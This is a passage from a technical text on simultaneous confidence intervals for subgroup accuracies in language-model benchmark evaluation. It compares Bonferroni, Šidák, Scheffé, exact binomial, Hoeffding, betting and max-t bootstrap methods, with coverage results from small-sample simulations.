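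Scheffé's critical value is far larger than the 20 means alone require. The sum of squares averages 20, so the critical value has to exceed √20, or 4.47, to allow for ordinary errors in every subgroup, but an interval for one mean depends on only one of those errors. If the evaluator reports only the 20 means with Scheffé's critical value, the chance that any interval misses its true mean is about one in 2.4 million rather than one in 20. A subgroup with 28 correct answers out of 40 would have an interval from 0.29 to 1. The excess also grows with the number of subgroups. *Valid post-selection inference* (2013) notes that Scheffé's constant grows like √m, compared with √(2 ln m) for separate, uncorrelated estimates.

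Šidák describes the same waste geometrically. Scheffé's guarantee corresponds to an ellipsoid that contains the vector of true means with 95% probability. The intervals for the individual means form a box around this ellipsoid, and the corners of the box raise the joint coverage above 95%.

Even for combinations of means, Bonferroni intervals for a long list chosen in advance are often narrower than Scheffé's. Dunn found that Bonferroni intervals for 50 contrasts (combinations whose weights sum to zero) among ten means were 0.8 times as long as Scheffé's, which became shorter only beyond about 1,260 contrasts. With 20 means and arbitrary combinations, Bonferroni intervals are narrower for up to about 2.4 million combinations. An evaluator could therefore list the pooled average of every possible set of the 20 languages, just over a million averages, and still get slightly narrower intervals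 from Bonferroni. Scheffé's method is worth using only when the evaluator cannot limit the combinations beforehand.

### Exact binomial intervals

All the critical values so far assume approximately normal errors. That assumption fails badly after a perfect score on 40 items. The estimated standard error is then zero, so the interval runs from 1.00 to 1.00, and no correction for the number of subgroups can widen it. Bowyer and colleagues found this on a real tool-use benchmark with 20 questions.

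The exact binomial interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, avoids the problem by working directly with the number of correct answers. Its lower limit is the accuracy at which the probability of getting at least as many correct answers as the model did is α′/2. Its upper limit is the accuracy at which the probability of getting at most that many is α′/2. The true accuracy lies below the lower limit only when the model gets an unusually high score, which happens with probability at most α′/2. Likewise, it lies above the upper limit with probability at most α′/2, so the interval misses with probability at most α′ at any sample size. With α′ = α/m, the union bound gives joint coverage of at least 1 − α.

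For 40 correct out of 40, the upper limit is 1. A model with accuracy p gets all 40 right with probability p⁴⁰, so the lower limit solves

p⁴⁰ = α′/2, or p = (α′/2)^(1/40).

For a perfect score on 40 items, the pointwise interval (α′ = 0.05) has a lower limit of 0.91. With 20 subgroups, α′ is 0.0025 and the limit drops to 0.85. A model with a true accuracy of 0.85 would get a perfect score on 40 items only about once in 700 runs, but with 20 subgroups there are 20 chances for this to happen. To reach a joint lower limit of 0.95, the model would need a perfect score on at least 131 items, compared with 72 for a pointwise limit.

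In less extreme cases, the exact interval is almost the same width as the normal one. For 32 correct out of 40, the joint normal interval runs from 0.61 to 0.99 and the exact one from 0.56 to 0.95. The exact interval sits lower because the normal approximation makes very low accuracies seem less plausible than they are and very high ones more plausible. Without this shift, the normal interval with critical value 3.02 misses a true accuracy of 0.80 in about 0.8% of runs with 40 items, more than three times its allotted 0.25%.

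The usual complaint about the exact interval is that it is too cautious. The number of correct answers moves in whole steps, so the tail probability rarely lands exactly on α′/2, and the actual coverage is usually above the stated level. Voráček and Orabona (2025), in *STaR-Bets*, still call it the best interval for binomial data that uses no added randomness. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval, which keeps every candidate accuracy p that satisfies

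|x̄ − p| ≤ c √( p(1 − p)/n ).

The Wilson interval uses the standard error at each candidate accuracy instead of at the observed one, so it doesn't shrink to zero width after a perfect score. The paper's advice is sensible for a single interval, but it isn't safe to apply to simultaneous intervals because the paper tested confidence levels only up to 99.5%, while with 20 subgroups each interval needs 99.75%. The paper also averaged its results over true accuracies spread evenly from 0 to 1, which hides poor coverage near 0 and 1.

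If a model's true accuracy on a 40-item subgroup is 0.995, the Wilson interval misses it whenever the model makes two or more mistakes, which happens in 1.7% of runs. Raising the critical value from 1.96 to 3.02 doesn't change this, because at both values the interval excludes 0.995 after 38 correct answers and includes it after 39. A 1.7% miss rate is well within the 5% that a pointwise interval allows, but it is about seven times the 0.25% that Bonferroni allows each of 20 subgroups. The exact interval is therefore worth using for models with accuracy near 1, because it is more conservative.

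*Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (Rykhtik, 2026) used exact intervals this way to evaluate two small models on 72 programming tasks. The study measured whether a second attempt helps after an automatic check rejects the first answer. It made four paired comparisons across three kinds of task and built joint bounds from 24 exact binomial intervals, each with error probability 0.05/24. For one model, a fresh attempt raised the success rate by 8.3 points, with a pointwise bootstrap interval from 2.8 to 15.3. But the joint bounds for all four comparisons included zero and effects of ten points in either direction, so the study could not determine whether a second attempt helps or harms.

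Much of that width comes from small groups. Two of the three task types had only 16 tasks each, and at this error level an exact interval for 0 out of 16 extends to 0.35. Rykhtik added the joint bounds after review and describes them as intentionally conservative.

### Hoeffding's bound

Exact binomial intervals need scores of 0 or 1. For partial credit, the evaluator can use Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any independent scores between 0 and 1. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) derives it in three steps. For any λ > 0, Markov's inequality bounds the chance that the average exceeds its mean by ε or more, using the expected value of an exponential of the total error. Independence turns that expected value into a product with one factor per item, and each factor is at most e^(λ²/8) because the scores stay between 0 and 1. This gives

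P( x̄ − μ ≥ ε ) ≤ e^(nλ²/8 − nλε),

and the best choice, λ = 4ε, makes the right-hand side e^(−2nε²). The same bound holds for errors in the other direction. Giving each of the m subgroups an error probability of α/m and solving for ε produces the joint interval

x̄ₖ ± √( ln(2m/α) / (2nₖ) ).

The formula doesn't require estimating a standard error, but this can make the interval much wider. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) points out that Hoeffding's interval in effect assumes the largest variance that such scores can have, 1/4. At an accuracy of 0.80, the variance is 0.16, and the joint Hoeffding interval for 20 subgroups is 51% wider than the normal one. At an accuracy of 0.95, it is nearly three times as wide.

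### Bounds that adapt to the variance

If the scores vary little, an interval that uses this fact can be much narrower. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, proved a bound that estimates the variance from the data and still holds at any sample size. In its two-sided form for m subgroups, the margin is

√( 2Vₖ ln(4m/α) / nₖ ) + 7 ln(4m/α) / ( 3(nₖ − 1) ),

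where Vₖ is the sample variance of the scores. The main term shrinks with the variance, while the other term pays for having to estimate it. That payment falls in proportion to 1/n, so it is negligible in huge samples and ruinous in small ones. These are the joint 95% intervals for 20 subgroups, cut off at 1:

| Method | 40 of 40 correct | 32 of 40 correct | 128 of 160 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
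| Normal | 1.00 to 1.00 | 0.61 to 0.99 | 0.70 to 0.90 |
| Exact binomial | 0.85 to 1.00 | 0.56 to 0.95 | 0.69 to 0.89 |
| Hoeffding | 0.71 to 1.00 | 0.51 to 1.00 | 0.66 to 0.94 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.56 to 1.00 | 0.11 to 1.00 | 0.57 to 1.00 |

With 0/1 scores and an accuracy of 0.80, a subgroup would need about 3,500 items before the empirical Bernstein interval became narrower than Hoeffding's. Fewer items are needed when partial-credit scores cluster tightly. If their standard deviation is 0.1, the empirical Bernstein interval becomes narrower at around 140 items, and with 2,000 items its margin is 1.7 points, compared with 4.1 for Hoeffding's.

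Betting intervals adapt to the variance with less unnecessary width. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) develops the method, which tests each candidate mean p with an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets, item by item, that the scores will exceed p. If p is the true mean, the bets are fair and the gambler's expected wealth stays at one. By Markov's inequality, the chance of finishing with 800 units or more is then at most 1/800. The evaluator rejects every p for which the gambler finishes with at least 800 units, then repeats the test with bets that the scores will fall below p. The interval contains the values of p that neither test rejects, so its error probability is at most 2/800, or 0.25%, which is the Bonferroni share for 20 subgroups.

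If all 40 answers are correct, a gambler who stakes everything each time multiplies the money by 1/p with every answer and ends with p⁻⁴⁰. That reaches 800 for every p up to 0.85, which is also the lower limit of the exact binomial interval. But a single wrong answer would bankrupt this gambler, so practical strategies bet less and do slightly worse after a perfect score. Voráček and Orabona adjust each stake to the number of items left and the money still needed. In their experiments on 0/1 scores, the resulting intervals were close in width to the best specialised ones, and the method also works for partial credit. Because the stakes depend on earlier scores, the evaluator should fix the order of the items in advance.

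Adapting to the variance can help more when estimating benchmark accuracy. Ye builds joint bounds for quantities such as the share of problems that a model solves at least half the time, using only the randomness within each problem. In a distribution fitted to real data with 128 answers per problem, that randomness was typically about 6% of the variance that ordinary formulas assume. On real answers, however, the guarantee at any sample size made Ye's intervals wider than those from a large-sample method with a Bonferroni correction, at every number of answers up to 128.

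All these guarantees require independent items within each subgroup, although the union bound allows any dependence between subgroups. An exact binomial interval on clustered questions can therefore miss the true mean more often than its stated error probability. If every passage has the same number of questions, the evaluator can average the scores within each passage and apply Hoeffding's bound or a betting interval to the averages. A language with 160 questions on 40 passages then has a sample size of 40, and its joint Hoeffding margin rises from 14 to 29 points. Arawjo found no earlier survey of interval methods for evaluations with fewer than 100 items, and compared the main methods by simulation.

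## The largest standardised error

Bonferroni's and Šidák's critical values are safe because they allow for the least favourable relation between the subgroups' errors. The max-t method instead estimates the actual relation and takes its critical value from the resulting distribution of the largest absolute standardised error in the family.

The method starts from a rearrangement. The interval for subgroup k contains the true mean when

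x̄ₖ − c × SEₖ ≤ μₖ ≤ x̄ₖ + c × SEₖ,

which is the same as |x̄ₖ − μₖ| ≤ c × SEₖ. Dividing both sides by SEₖ turns this into |tₖ| ≤ c, where tₖ is the standardised error. All the intervals contain their means exactly when every |tₖ| is at most c, and that happens exactly when the largest one is. So

P( every interval contains its mean ) = P( max |tₖ| ≤ c ).

Unlike the union bound, this is an equality, so the smallest c that gives joint coverage of 1 − α is the 1 − α quantile of the largest absolute standardised error. With α = 0.05, the largest error stays below this value in 95% of runs.

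For 20 independent subgroups with normal errors, this quantile is Šidák's critical value of 3.016. When the errors are correlated, the quantile is lower and usually has no simple formula, so the evaluator finds it by simulation.

Econometricians call the resulting set of intervals a sup-t band. *Simultaneous confidence bands* (Montiel Olea and Plagborg-Møller, 2019) compares it with the pointwise, Bonferroni, Šidák and Scheffé intervals. In large samples, all of these take the form "estimate ± c standard errors" and differ only in c. The max-t value is by definition the smallest c that achieves the joint coverage. It is at least the pointwise value and at most Šidák's, and it equals the pointwise value when all the errors are perfectly correlated.

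### Why the errors are standardised first

If the evaluator skips the division by SEₖ and uses the 95% quantile of the largest raw error, max |x̄ₖ − μₖ|, as the margin for every subgroup, the joint guarantee still holds, and all the intervals have the same width. In the 2,000-item evaluation, the margin is ±17.7 points. The mean of a 160-item language has a standard error of 3.2 points and is almost never off by 17.7, so the margin depends almost entirely on the ten 40-item languages. It equals 2.80 of their standard errors, the critical value for a family of ten.

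Standardising measures each error against the noise expected for its own subgroup:

| | Common raw margin | Standardised margin |
|---|---|---|
| 160-item language, accuracy 0.80 | ±17.7 points | ±9.5 points |
| 40-item language, accuracy 0.80 | ±17.7 points | ±19.1 points |
| Chance that one 160-item interval misses | less than 1 in 40 million | 0.26% |
| Chance that one 40-item interval misses | 0.51% | 0.26% |

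The large languages gain 8.2 points and the small ones lose 1.4. The common margin in effect allocates the whole 5% error probability to the small languages, which makes the large languages' intervals nearly three times as wide as their pointwise ones.

A reader who cares only about the widest interval in the table should still prefer the common margin. Montiel Olea and Plagborg-Møller acknowledge this, but argue that a researcher seldom knows which estimates the audience cares about. They measure a reader's regret as the width of the intervals, weighted by what that reader cares about, divided by the smallest weighted width that any joint method could achieve for that reader. For someone interested in a single language, the ideal method would give that language its pointwise interval and leave all the others uselessly wide.

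By this measure, standardised intervals are 1.54 times too wide for a reader interested in only one language, whatever its size. The common margin is 1.43 times too wide for a small language and 2.86 times too wide for a large one. Montiel Olea and Plagborg-Møller prove that the max-t intervals have the smallest worst-case regret of all joint intervals whose widths do not depend on where the estimates fall. The proof assumes normal errors with known standard errors, so it is a good argument for standardising when subgroups are large and a weaker one when they are small.

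Standardising is also necessary in practice when a family mixes scales. If an evaluator reports accuracies between 0 and 1 alongside quality ratings from 1 to 10, the largest raw error will nearly always come from a rating, and the intervals for the accuracies will be far too wide.

### Computing the critical value

The normal version of the max-t method has five steps:

1. Compute each subgroup's mean and standard error, and estimate the correlation matrix of the means from the item scores, allowing for clusters.
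2. Draw one random vector (Z₁, …, Zₘ) from a multivariate normal distribution in which every entry has mean 0 and variance 1 and the correlations are the estimated ones.
3. Record the largest absolute entry, max |Zₖ|.
4. Repeat the draw many times, and take as c the value that 95% of the recorded maxima do not exceed.
5. Report x̄ₖ ± c × SEₖ for every subgroup.

Each draw simulates the noise in one rerun of the evaluation. The simulation doesn't require the true means, because subtracting them from the estimates removes them from the standardised errors.

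The number of draws matters more here than for an ordinary average, because c lies in the tail of the distribution. For 20 independent subgroups, 1,000 draws give a typical error of about 0.04 in c, which is larger than many of the reductions in c that the method can offer. With 100,000 draws, the error is about 0.004. Drawing 100,000 vectors of length 20 takes only a moment, so there is no reason to use fewer.

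The normal distribution does not account for the uncertainty in the standard errors. In *Model-based simultaneous inference for multiple subgroups and multiple endpoints* (2020), Vogel, Schaarschmidt and colleagues measured the consequences by simulating clinical trials with between 20 and 500 patients in total. They tested for a treatment effect in the whole population and in two subgroups. Their method fits a separate model to each group and estimates the correlations from each patient's contributions to the models, so the groups may overlap.

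In simulations of small trials with no treatment effect, the normal version gave false positives in more than 5% of datasets. Replacing the normal distribution with a multivariate t distribution, with degrees of freedom matched to each model, brought the error rate close to 5% at every sample size, and the tests were less conservative than Bonferroni's. A draw from a multivariate t distribution with ν degrees of freedom is a normal vector divided by the square root of V/ν, where V is an independent chi-squared variable with ν degrees of freedom. The simulated outcomes were normally distributed, though, and the t distribution corrects for a noisy standard error but not for the skewed distribution of a 0/1 average near 1.

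### Resampling instead of drawing normal vectors

The bootstrap version replaces the normal vectors with resampled data, so it needs no estimate of the correlation matrix:

1. Draw a new dataset of the same size from the observed one, with replacement.
2. Compute every subgroup's mean in the new dataset, x̄ₖ*, and its standardised difference from the original estimate, |x̄ₖ* − x̄ₖ| / SEₖ.
3. Record the largest of these differences.
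4. Repeat many times and take the 95% quantile of the recorded values as c.

The observed means stand in for the true means, and the resampled means stand in for the estimates that other evaluators would get. If no formula for SEₖ is available, one can use the standard deviation of x̄ₖ* across the resamples instead, as in Montiel Olea and Plagborg-Møller's algorithm.

The resampling has to copy the way the evaluator obtained the data. If the test has several questions per passage, the evaluator resamples whole passages with all their questions. For MGSM, the evaluator resamples whole problems with all ten translations. The same draw must be used for all the subgroups. Resampling each language separately would destroy the correlation between a problem's translations, which the method is supposed to capture. In the 2,000-item evaluation, by contrast, the evaluator drew each language's questions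 independently, so it is right to resample within languages and keep their sizes at 160 and 40.

Some versions of the bootstrap recompute the standard error in every resample to account for its uncertainty. With 0/1 scores this can fail completely. If 38 out of 40 answers are correct, about 13% of the resamples contain no wrong answer, so their standard error is zero and their standardised difference is infinite. The 95% quantile is then infinite too, because more than 5% of the resamples are affected.

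Montiel Olea and Plagborg-Møller also describe a variant without standard errors. It takes an ordinary percentile interval for each subgroup, cutting off the same share ζ of the resampled means at each end, and lowers ζ until 95% of the resamples have all their means inside the intervals. With 20 subgroups, ζ is between 0.125%, the Bonferroni value, and 2.5%, the pointwise value. The intervals need not be symmetric, so they can extend further below a high accuracy than above it. But at the Bonferroni value, only about 12 of 10,000 resamples lie beyond each limit, so the variant needs many resamples.

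The multiplier bootstrap avoids recomputing the means. It keeps the data fixed and gives each cluster c a random weight e_c from the standard normal distribution. With Dₖc, the summed deviations from the covariance formula for clustered items, one draw of the maximum is

max over k of | Σ_c e_c Dₖc | / (nₖ SEₖ).

A passage on which the model did unusually badly pushes the errors of all its subgroups in the same direction, and the shared weight e_c preserves that link. Given the data, the sums are exactly normal, with the correlations estimated by the clustered formula. The multiplier bootstrap with normal weights therefore gives the same c as the five-step normal version, apart from simulation noise, but it doesn't need the correlation matrix, which would cover about 12.5 million pairs for 5,000 subgroups.

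*Low Rank for Rank* (2026) uses the multiplier version to rank language models on specific tasks from sparse pairwise comparisons. A model's rank depends on the signs of all the gaps between it and its competitors, and the estimated gaps are correlated because they share tasks, models and comparisons. The normal weights reproduce these correlations without a separate formula for each source of dependence.

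### How much the correlations save

Suppose the 20 labels in a table are ten pairs of duplicates. The evaluator might report scores by language and by country, for example, when each language in the test comes from a different country. Both labels in a pair cover the same items and have the same error, so the largest of the 20 standardised errors is the largest of ten. The max-t critical value is 2.80, while Bonferroni's is still 3.02 because it depends on the number of labels. The max-t intervals are therefore 7% narrower, and Bonferroni intervals would need about 17% more items to match them. The evaluator doesn't have to notice the duplicates, because the estimated correlation matrix has a 1 for each pair, which makes the simulated maxima smaller.

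Partial correlation saves much less than one might expect. If every pair among 20 subgroups has the same correlation, the 95% critical values under the normal approximation are:

| Correlation of every pair | Max-t critical value | Narrower than Bonferroni by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.02 | less than 1% |
| 0.3 | 2.98 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 2.91 | 4% |
| 0.9 | 2.48 | 18% |
| 1 | 1.96 | 35% |

The ten language means of MGSM, with a correlation of about 0.28, would have a max-t critical value of 2.78, compared with 2.81 for Bonferroni. For most tables of languages or demographic groups, then, the simpler Bonferroni method gives intervals only about one percent wider.

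Max-t intervals are much narrower than Bonferroni's only when the estimates are very highly correlated. In the 2017 working-paper version of their article, Montiel Olea and Plagborg-Møller found that max-t intervals were about 35% narrower for the effect of a monetary policy shock on output, followed over time, and 15% narrower for one regression coefficient estimated with different sets of control variables. Estimates of the effect in successive months are highly correlated, and so are the estimates of the coefficient. In model evaluation, the means of nested subgroups come closest to this level of correlation. If one subgroup makes up 80% of another, their means have a correlation of about 0.89. Related metrics computed on the same answers can also be this highly correlated.

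Because moderate correlations have a weak effect on the critical value, wrongly assuming one barely lowers joint coverage. An evaluator who assumed a correlation of 0.3 when the subgroups were really independent would use a critical value of 2.98 instead of 3.02 and still get joint coverage of 94.4%. Wrongly assuming a correlation of 0.9 would reduce coverage to 77%.

Mistakes in the standard errors matter more. In the earlier example with four questions per passage, ignoring the clusters makes the standard errors too small by a factor of 1.38. Intervals for twenty independent languages would then have joint coverage of only 56%, even with the correct critical value of 3.02. Checking for clusters is therefore usually more useful than replacing Bonferroni's critical value with the max-t one.

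### A leaderboard with joint intervals

Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, apply the normal version to a ranking of language models. The family is 20 models' ranking scores, estimated from 32,980 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same prompt. One of the three scores they study is the average probability that people prefer a model's answer to another model's.

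Each model appears in only some of the comparisons, so a ranking score is not a plain average of observed results. Frauen and colleagues predict the missing preferences with a machine-learning model and correct the predictions with the observed ones. This gives each prompt a contribution to the error of each score, analogous to the deviation sᵢ − x̄ₖ for a subgroup mean. They use these contributions to estimate the covariance matrix, convert it to correlations, draw 100,000 normal vectors and take the 95% quantile of the largest absolute entry. They also compute Bonferroni intervals.

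The max-t intervals are unlikely to be much narrower here. All three kinds of ranking score have a fixed total, so if one model's score is too high, the others must be too low on average. If the 20 scores have similar standard errors, their pairwise correlations average −1/19, or about −0.05. Unless a few pairs are far from that average, the critical value stays close to 3.02.

Their synthetic experiments, where the true scores are known, show that coverage depends heavily on the standard errors. With three models and 1,000 to 3,000 prompts, the corrected intervals had coverage between 85% and 97% across nine settings. With 100 runs per setting, only the lowest of these figures is clearly below 95%. Intervals built on the uncorrected predictions covered the true scores in only 5 to 20% of runs. Their standard errors left out the prediction error, and on the real Chatbot Arena data these intervals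 had almost no width. The right critical value cannot fix this, because multiplying it by a standard error close to zero still gives a margin close to zero.

### More subgroups than items

The usual justification for the max-t method assumes a fixed number of subgroups and a growing number of items. Montiel Olea and Plagborg-Møller make this assumption and warn that the normal approximation may get worse as the number of estimates grows. An evaluator who crosses language, topic, difficulty and question format can easily have more subgroups than items. The correlation matrix then has more rows than observations, so it cannot be inverted. This rules out the usual joint confidence ellipsoid.

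Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and Kato (2012), in *Gaussian approximations and multiplier bootstrap for maxima of sums*, proved that the maximum can still behave well. Let T be the largest of m standardised sums over N independent observations, and let Z be the largest entry of a normal vector with the same covariances. Under their conditions,

| P(T ≤ x) − P(Z ≤ x) | ≤ K / Nᵃ for every x,

where K and a are positive constants that do not depend on N or m. The theorem concerns the largest signed sum, but it covers the largest absolute one if each sum and its negative count as two separate entries. It places no general restriction on how the sums are correlated.

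They also proved that the multiplier bootstrap gives the right quantile when the covariances are unknown. Its accuracy depends mainly on the largest error in any single entry of the estimated covariance matrix. That error can be small even when m is far larger than N, although the matrix as a whole is then poorly estimated. The ordinary bootstrap gives the same quantile in the limit.

In plain words, the theorem has three conditions. The observations must be independent, so with clustered items N counts clusters. Every sum must have a variance that is neither close to zero nor unbounded. And no single observation may have much influence on any of the sums. If B is the largest possible value of a single term, scaled so that each sum has variance 1 after division by √N, the last condition requires

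B² × (ln(mN))⁷ / N

to shrink towards zero at least as fast as some power of 1/N. The number of subgroups enters only through its logarithm, so m may grow much faster than N.

This result depends on the shape of the confidence set. *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting For High-Dimensional, Assumption-Free Inference* (Rinaldo, Wasserman and colleagues, 2018) uses box-shaped confidence sets partly for this reason. A box immediately gives a simultaneous interval for each estimand, and the normal approximation for boxes depends only logarithmically on the dimension.

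The theorem doesn't show that the approximation is good at the size of a typical evaluation. With 1,000 subgroups and 2,000 items, (ln(mN))⁷ is about 135 million, and dividing it by 2,000 still gives a number far from zero. Chernozhukov and colleagues found in a simulation that the approximation worked well, and best in the tail, the part that matters for c. The theorem therefore gives reason to expect that a large number of subgroups doesn't by itself make the approximation fail, but the evaluator still has to check whether the data are adequate.

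### Why small subgroups break the conditions

For subgroup means, the condition on influence turns into a condition on the smallest subgroup. An item outside subgroup k contributes nothing to its standardised error. An item inside it contributes (sᵢ − μₖ) / (σₖ√nₖ), where σₖ is the standard deviation of one score. If the accuracy is above one half, a wrong answer has the largest influence, and its squared contribution is

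B² / N = μₖ / ( nₖ(1 − μₖ) ).

The total number of items cancels out, so adding 10,000 English questions to the evaluation would not improve the normal approximation for Swahili. The denominator on the right is the expected number of wrong answers in the subgroup. At an accuracy of 0.80, a 160-item language has 32 expected wrong answers, and each contributes 0.16 of a standard error. A 40-item language has eight, which contribute 0.32 each. At an accuracy of 0.95, a 40-item language has two expected wrong answers, and each contributes 0.69 of a standard error.

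With so few wrong answers, the score moves in large steps and its distribution is lopsided. An accuracy close to 1 also violates the condition on the variance, because the variance of a 0/1 score approaches zero there. Another problem is that the estimated standard error shrinks when the model happens to do well. With 38 or more correct answers out of 40, an interval with c = 3.02 lies entirely above 0.80, and these cases account for most of its 0.8% miss rate.

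The 160-item intervals do better but still miss in about 0.5% of runs, twice their share of the allowed 5%. Exact binomial calculations give a joint coverage of about 87% for all 20 intervals, compared with 95% under the normal approximation. Using Student's t to account for the estimated standard errors hardly helps. It raises the critical value to about 3.23 for the small languages, but the interval after 38 correct answers would need a critical value of 4.35 to reach down to 0.80.

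Using more draws or switching between normal vectors and resampling does not solve this problem. If a subgroup has a perfect score, for example, every resample is also perfect, so the interval still has zero width.

An evaluator can instead keep the max-t method for subgroups with plenty of both right and wrong answers and use exact binomial intervals for the rest. The union bound allows this if the two sets split the 5% error probability between them. If each set gets 2.5% in the 2,000-item evaluation, the ten small languages get exact intervals with an error probability of 0.25% each. The ten large ones use the 97.5% quantile of their own largest standardised error, which is again 3.02, so their intervals stay practically the same. The evaluator should assign subgroups to the two sets before seeing the scores, based on the number of items and the accuracy expected from earlier evaluations.

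## Measured coverage in small evaluations

Arawjo used simulations to measure how often joint intervals all contain their true values when an evaluation has 100 items or fewer. The results determine the default methods in evalstats, the Python package published with the paper. The simulated intervals are for differences between models that answer the same items, so only part of the evidence applies to subgroup means.

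### The evalstats simulations

Each simulated evaluation compares 3, 5, 10 or 20 models on 15 to 100 shared items. The family is every pairwise difference in mean score: three for three models and 190 for twenty. Arawjo generated binary scores, continuous scores between 0 and 1, and Likert scores (whole-number ratings from 1 to 5). Some distributions are awkward, such as binary scores with pass rates of 0.02 or 0.98, or continuous scores of which 70% are exactly zero. In some scenarios the models are equally good, and in others they differ by 0.2 or 0.4 standard deviations. Each combination of settings, or cell, has 300 simulated datasets.

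The Bonferroni and Šidák methods widen a base interval that suits small samples. The base interval is the Bonett–Price interval for binary scores, a t interval on a transformed scale for continuous scores, and a Bayesian interval for Likert scores. The joint bootstrap uses the same base intervals but chooses their error probability by resampling. The max-t method needs its own bootstrap intervals, so its results reflect a different base interval as well as a different critical value.

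These are the results when the models really differ:

| Scores | Method | Average joint coverage | Worst cell | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Šidák | 0.981 | 0.927 | 0.357 |
| Binary | Bonferroni | 0.975 | 0.913 | 0.375 |
| Binary | Joint bootstrap | 0.962 | 0.483 | 0.330 |
| Binary | Max-t | 0.864 | 0.033 | 0.312 |
| Continuous | Šidák | 0.965 | 0.920 | 0.228 |
| Continuous | Bonferroni | 0.964 | 0.920 | 0.233 |
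| Continuous | Joint bootstrap | 0.953 | 0.913 | 0.218 |
| Continuous | Max-t | 0.960 | 0.917 | 0.256 |
| Likert | Šidák | 0.957 | 0.897 | 0.865 |
| Likert | Bonferroni | 0.963 | 0.910 | 0.947 |
| Likert | Joint bootstrap | 0.942 | 0.853 | 0.827 |
| Likert | Max-t | 0.957 | 0.897 | 0.975 |

The lowest coverage among many cells is partly due to chance. With 300 datasets per cell, an estimated coverage near 0.95 has a standard error of 0.013, so the lowest of several hundred estimates would be around 0.91 even if true coverage were 0.95 in every cell. Šidák's worst cells are therefore no cause for concern, except perhaps the 0.897 on Likert scores. A coverage of 0.033 is too low to be due to chance.

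On continuous and Likert scores, max-t covers the true differences about as often as Šidák, but its intervals are 12 to 13% wider. Its coverage is too low only on binary scores, where it averages 0.78 with 15 items, 0.88 with 30, 0.93 with 50 and 0.95 with 100. The number of models hardly affects coverage, which is 0.905 with three models and 0.906 with twenty.

As a check, Arawjo drew small samples from the results of real models on public benchmarks and treated the full benchmark score as the truth. The joint check used only binary scores, with three or five models and 10 to 100 items. Max-t again had low coverage, averaging 0.821 with 0.037 in its worst cell, while Šidák averaged 0.983 with 0.937 in its worst cell.

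Arawjo recommends Šidák intervals below 100 items and finds that max-t intervals come closer to the 95% coverage target at around 200. In a final test of the whole package with its automatic choices, on up to ten models and 15 to 1,000 items, joint coverage was 0.969 for binary, 0.962 for continuous and 0.958 for Likert scores.

### How an interval shrinks to nothing

On one binary item, the difference between two models' scores is −1, 0 or 1, and it is 0 whenever both are right or both are wrong. In one of Arawjo's scenarios, both models are right on 90% of items, only the second is right on 8%, and both are wrong on the remaining 2%, so the true difference is eight percentage points. But a sample of 15 items has a 29% chance of containing no disagreements. Every observed and resampled difference is then zero, so the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0 to 0 whatever the critical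 value. With 100 items, the chance of a sample with no disagreements is about 1 in 4,000.

If the models score differently on exactly one of the 15 items, about 36% of resamples leave that item out and produce the infinite standardised errors described earlier.

This also explains why max-t looks much better when the models are equally good, with an average coverage of 0.954. An interval from 0 to 0 is correct if the true difference is zero. An evaluator who tested the method only on identical models would miss most of the problem.

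The Bonett–Price interval avoids shrinking to zero width when models agree on every item by adding one imaginary disagreement in each direction before computing the standard error. If three models agree on all 15 items, each joint interval for a pairwise difference extends 20 points on either side of zero.

In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, a small model sorted 120 support tickets using eight different prompts. Arawjo repeatedly drew 20 tickets and built intervals for all 28 differences between prompts. With the same Šidák correction, at least one bootstrap interval missed the true difference in about 90% of draws, compared with 0.6% for Bonett–Price. So correcting for multiple comparisons does not fix an interval that is unreliable for a single comparison. The Bonett–Price error rate is far below the 5% allowed, but the intervals are so wide that they ruled out the worst prompt in only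 3% of draws.

### An unexplained gap between Bonferroni and Šidák

In the table, Bonferroni's intervals are 2% wider than Šidák's for continuous scores, 5% wider for binary scores and 9% wider for Likert scores. The formulas imply much smaller gaps, because their critical values differ by less than 0.5% for families of 3 to 190 differences, even if Student's t replaces the normal distribution at 15 items.

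On binary scores, Bonferroni intervals had lower coverage than Šidák intervals in both the synthetic and the benchmark data. This is even harder to explain, because if both methods widen the same base interval on the same data, each Bonferroni interval contains the corresponding Šidák interval and must cover at least as often.

Arawjo states that the methods share a base interval but doesn't explain the gap. The Bonferroni results most likely come from different base intervals, since a different random sample would be unlikely to change average widths by 9%. Either way, the table is not evidence that Šidák's correction gives meaningfully narrower intervals than Bonferroni's. It is useful for comparing both corrections with the bootstrap methods.

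### From model differences to subgroup means

The collapse can also happen to a subgroup mean, but less easily than to a difference between two similar models. When two models answer the same items, only the items they disagree on provide information about the difference, and similar models seldom disagree. If two models each have an accuracy of 0.80 and agree on 95% of items, they disagree on about two items in a 40-item test, while each gets about eight wrong. Max-t should therefore become usable at a smaller sample size for a subgroup mean than for the difference, unless the accuracy is close to 0 or 1.

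Near those extremes, the bootstrap also fails for single means. A model with a true accuracy of 0.98 gets all 15 items right in 74% of runs, and the bootstrap interval then has both endpoints at 1. Across Arawjo's binary scenarios with 15 items, pointwise 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true mean 69% of the time, compared with 96% for Wilson intervals.

Bootstrap intervals for gaps between disjoint subgroups can also have coverage below the nominal level. *On the Assessment of Bootstrap Intervals for Samples of Fixed Size* (2024) finds that 90% intervals comparing two proportions from separate samples of 30 and 60 observations had coverage below 90% for most true values, and zero in the worst case. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024) finds that simultaneous bootstrap sets for differences between shares, such as support for political parties,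 also cover too rarely when samples or shares are small.

Arawjo's joint simulations do not include subgroup means, but with binary scores and independent subgroups one can calculate the joint coverage exactly. This table does so for 20 subgroups, with a 0.25% error probability for each interval:

| Method | The 2,000-item evaluation, accuracy 0.80 | 20 subgroups of 40 items, accuracy 0.995 |
|---|---|---|
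| Normal | 87% | less than 0.1% |
| Wilson | 95% | 71% |
| Exact binomial | 97% | 98% |

All three methods adjust for 20 subgroups in the same way, so the differences in coverage come entirely from the base interval. The Wilson interval, Arawjo's default for a single binary mean, works well here when accuracy is 0.80 but not when the model is nearly perfect.

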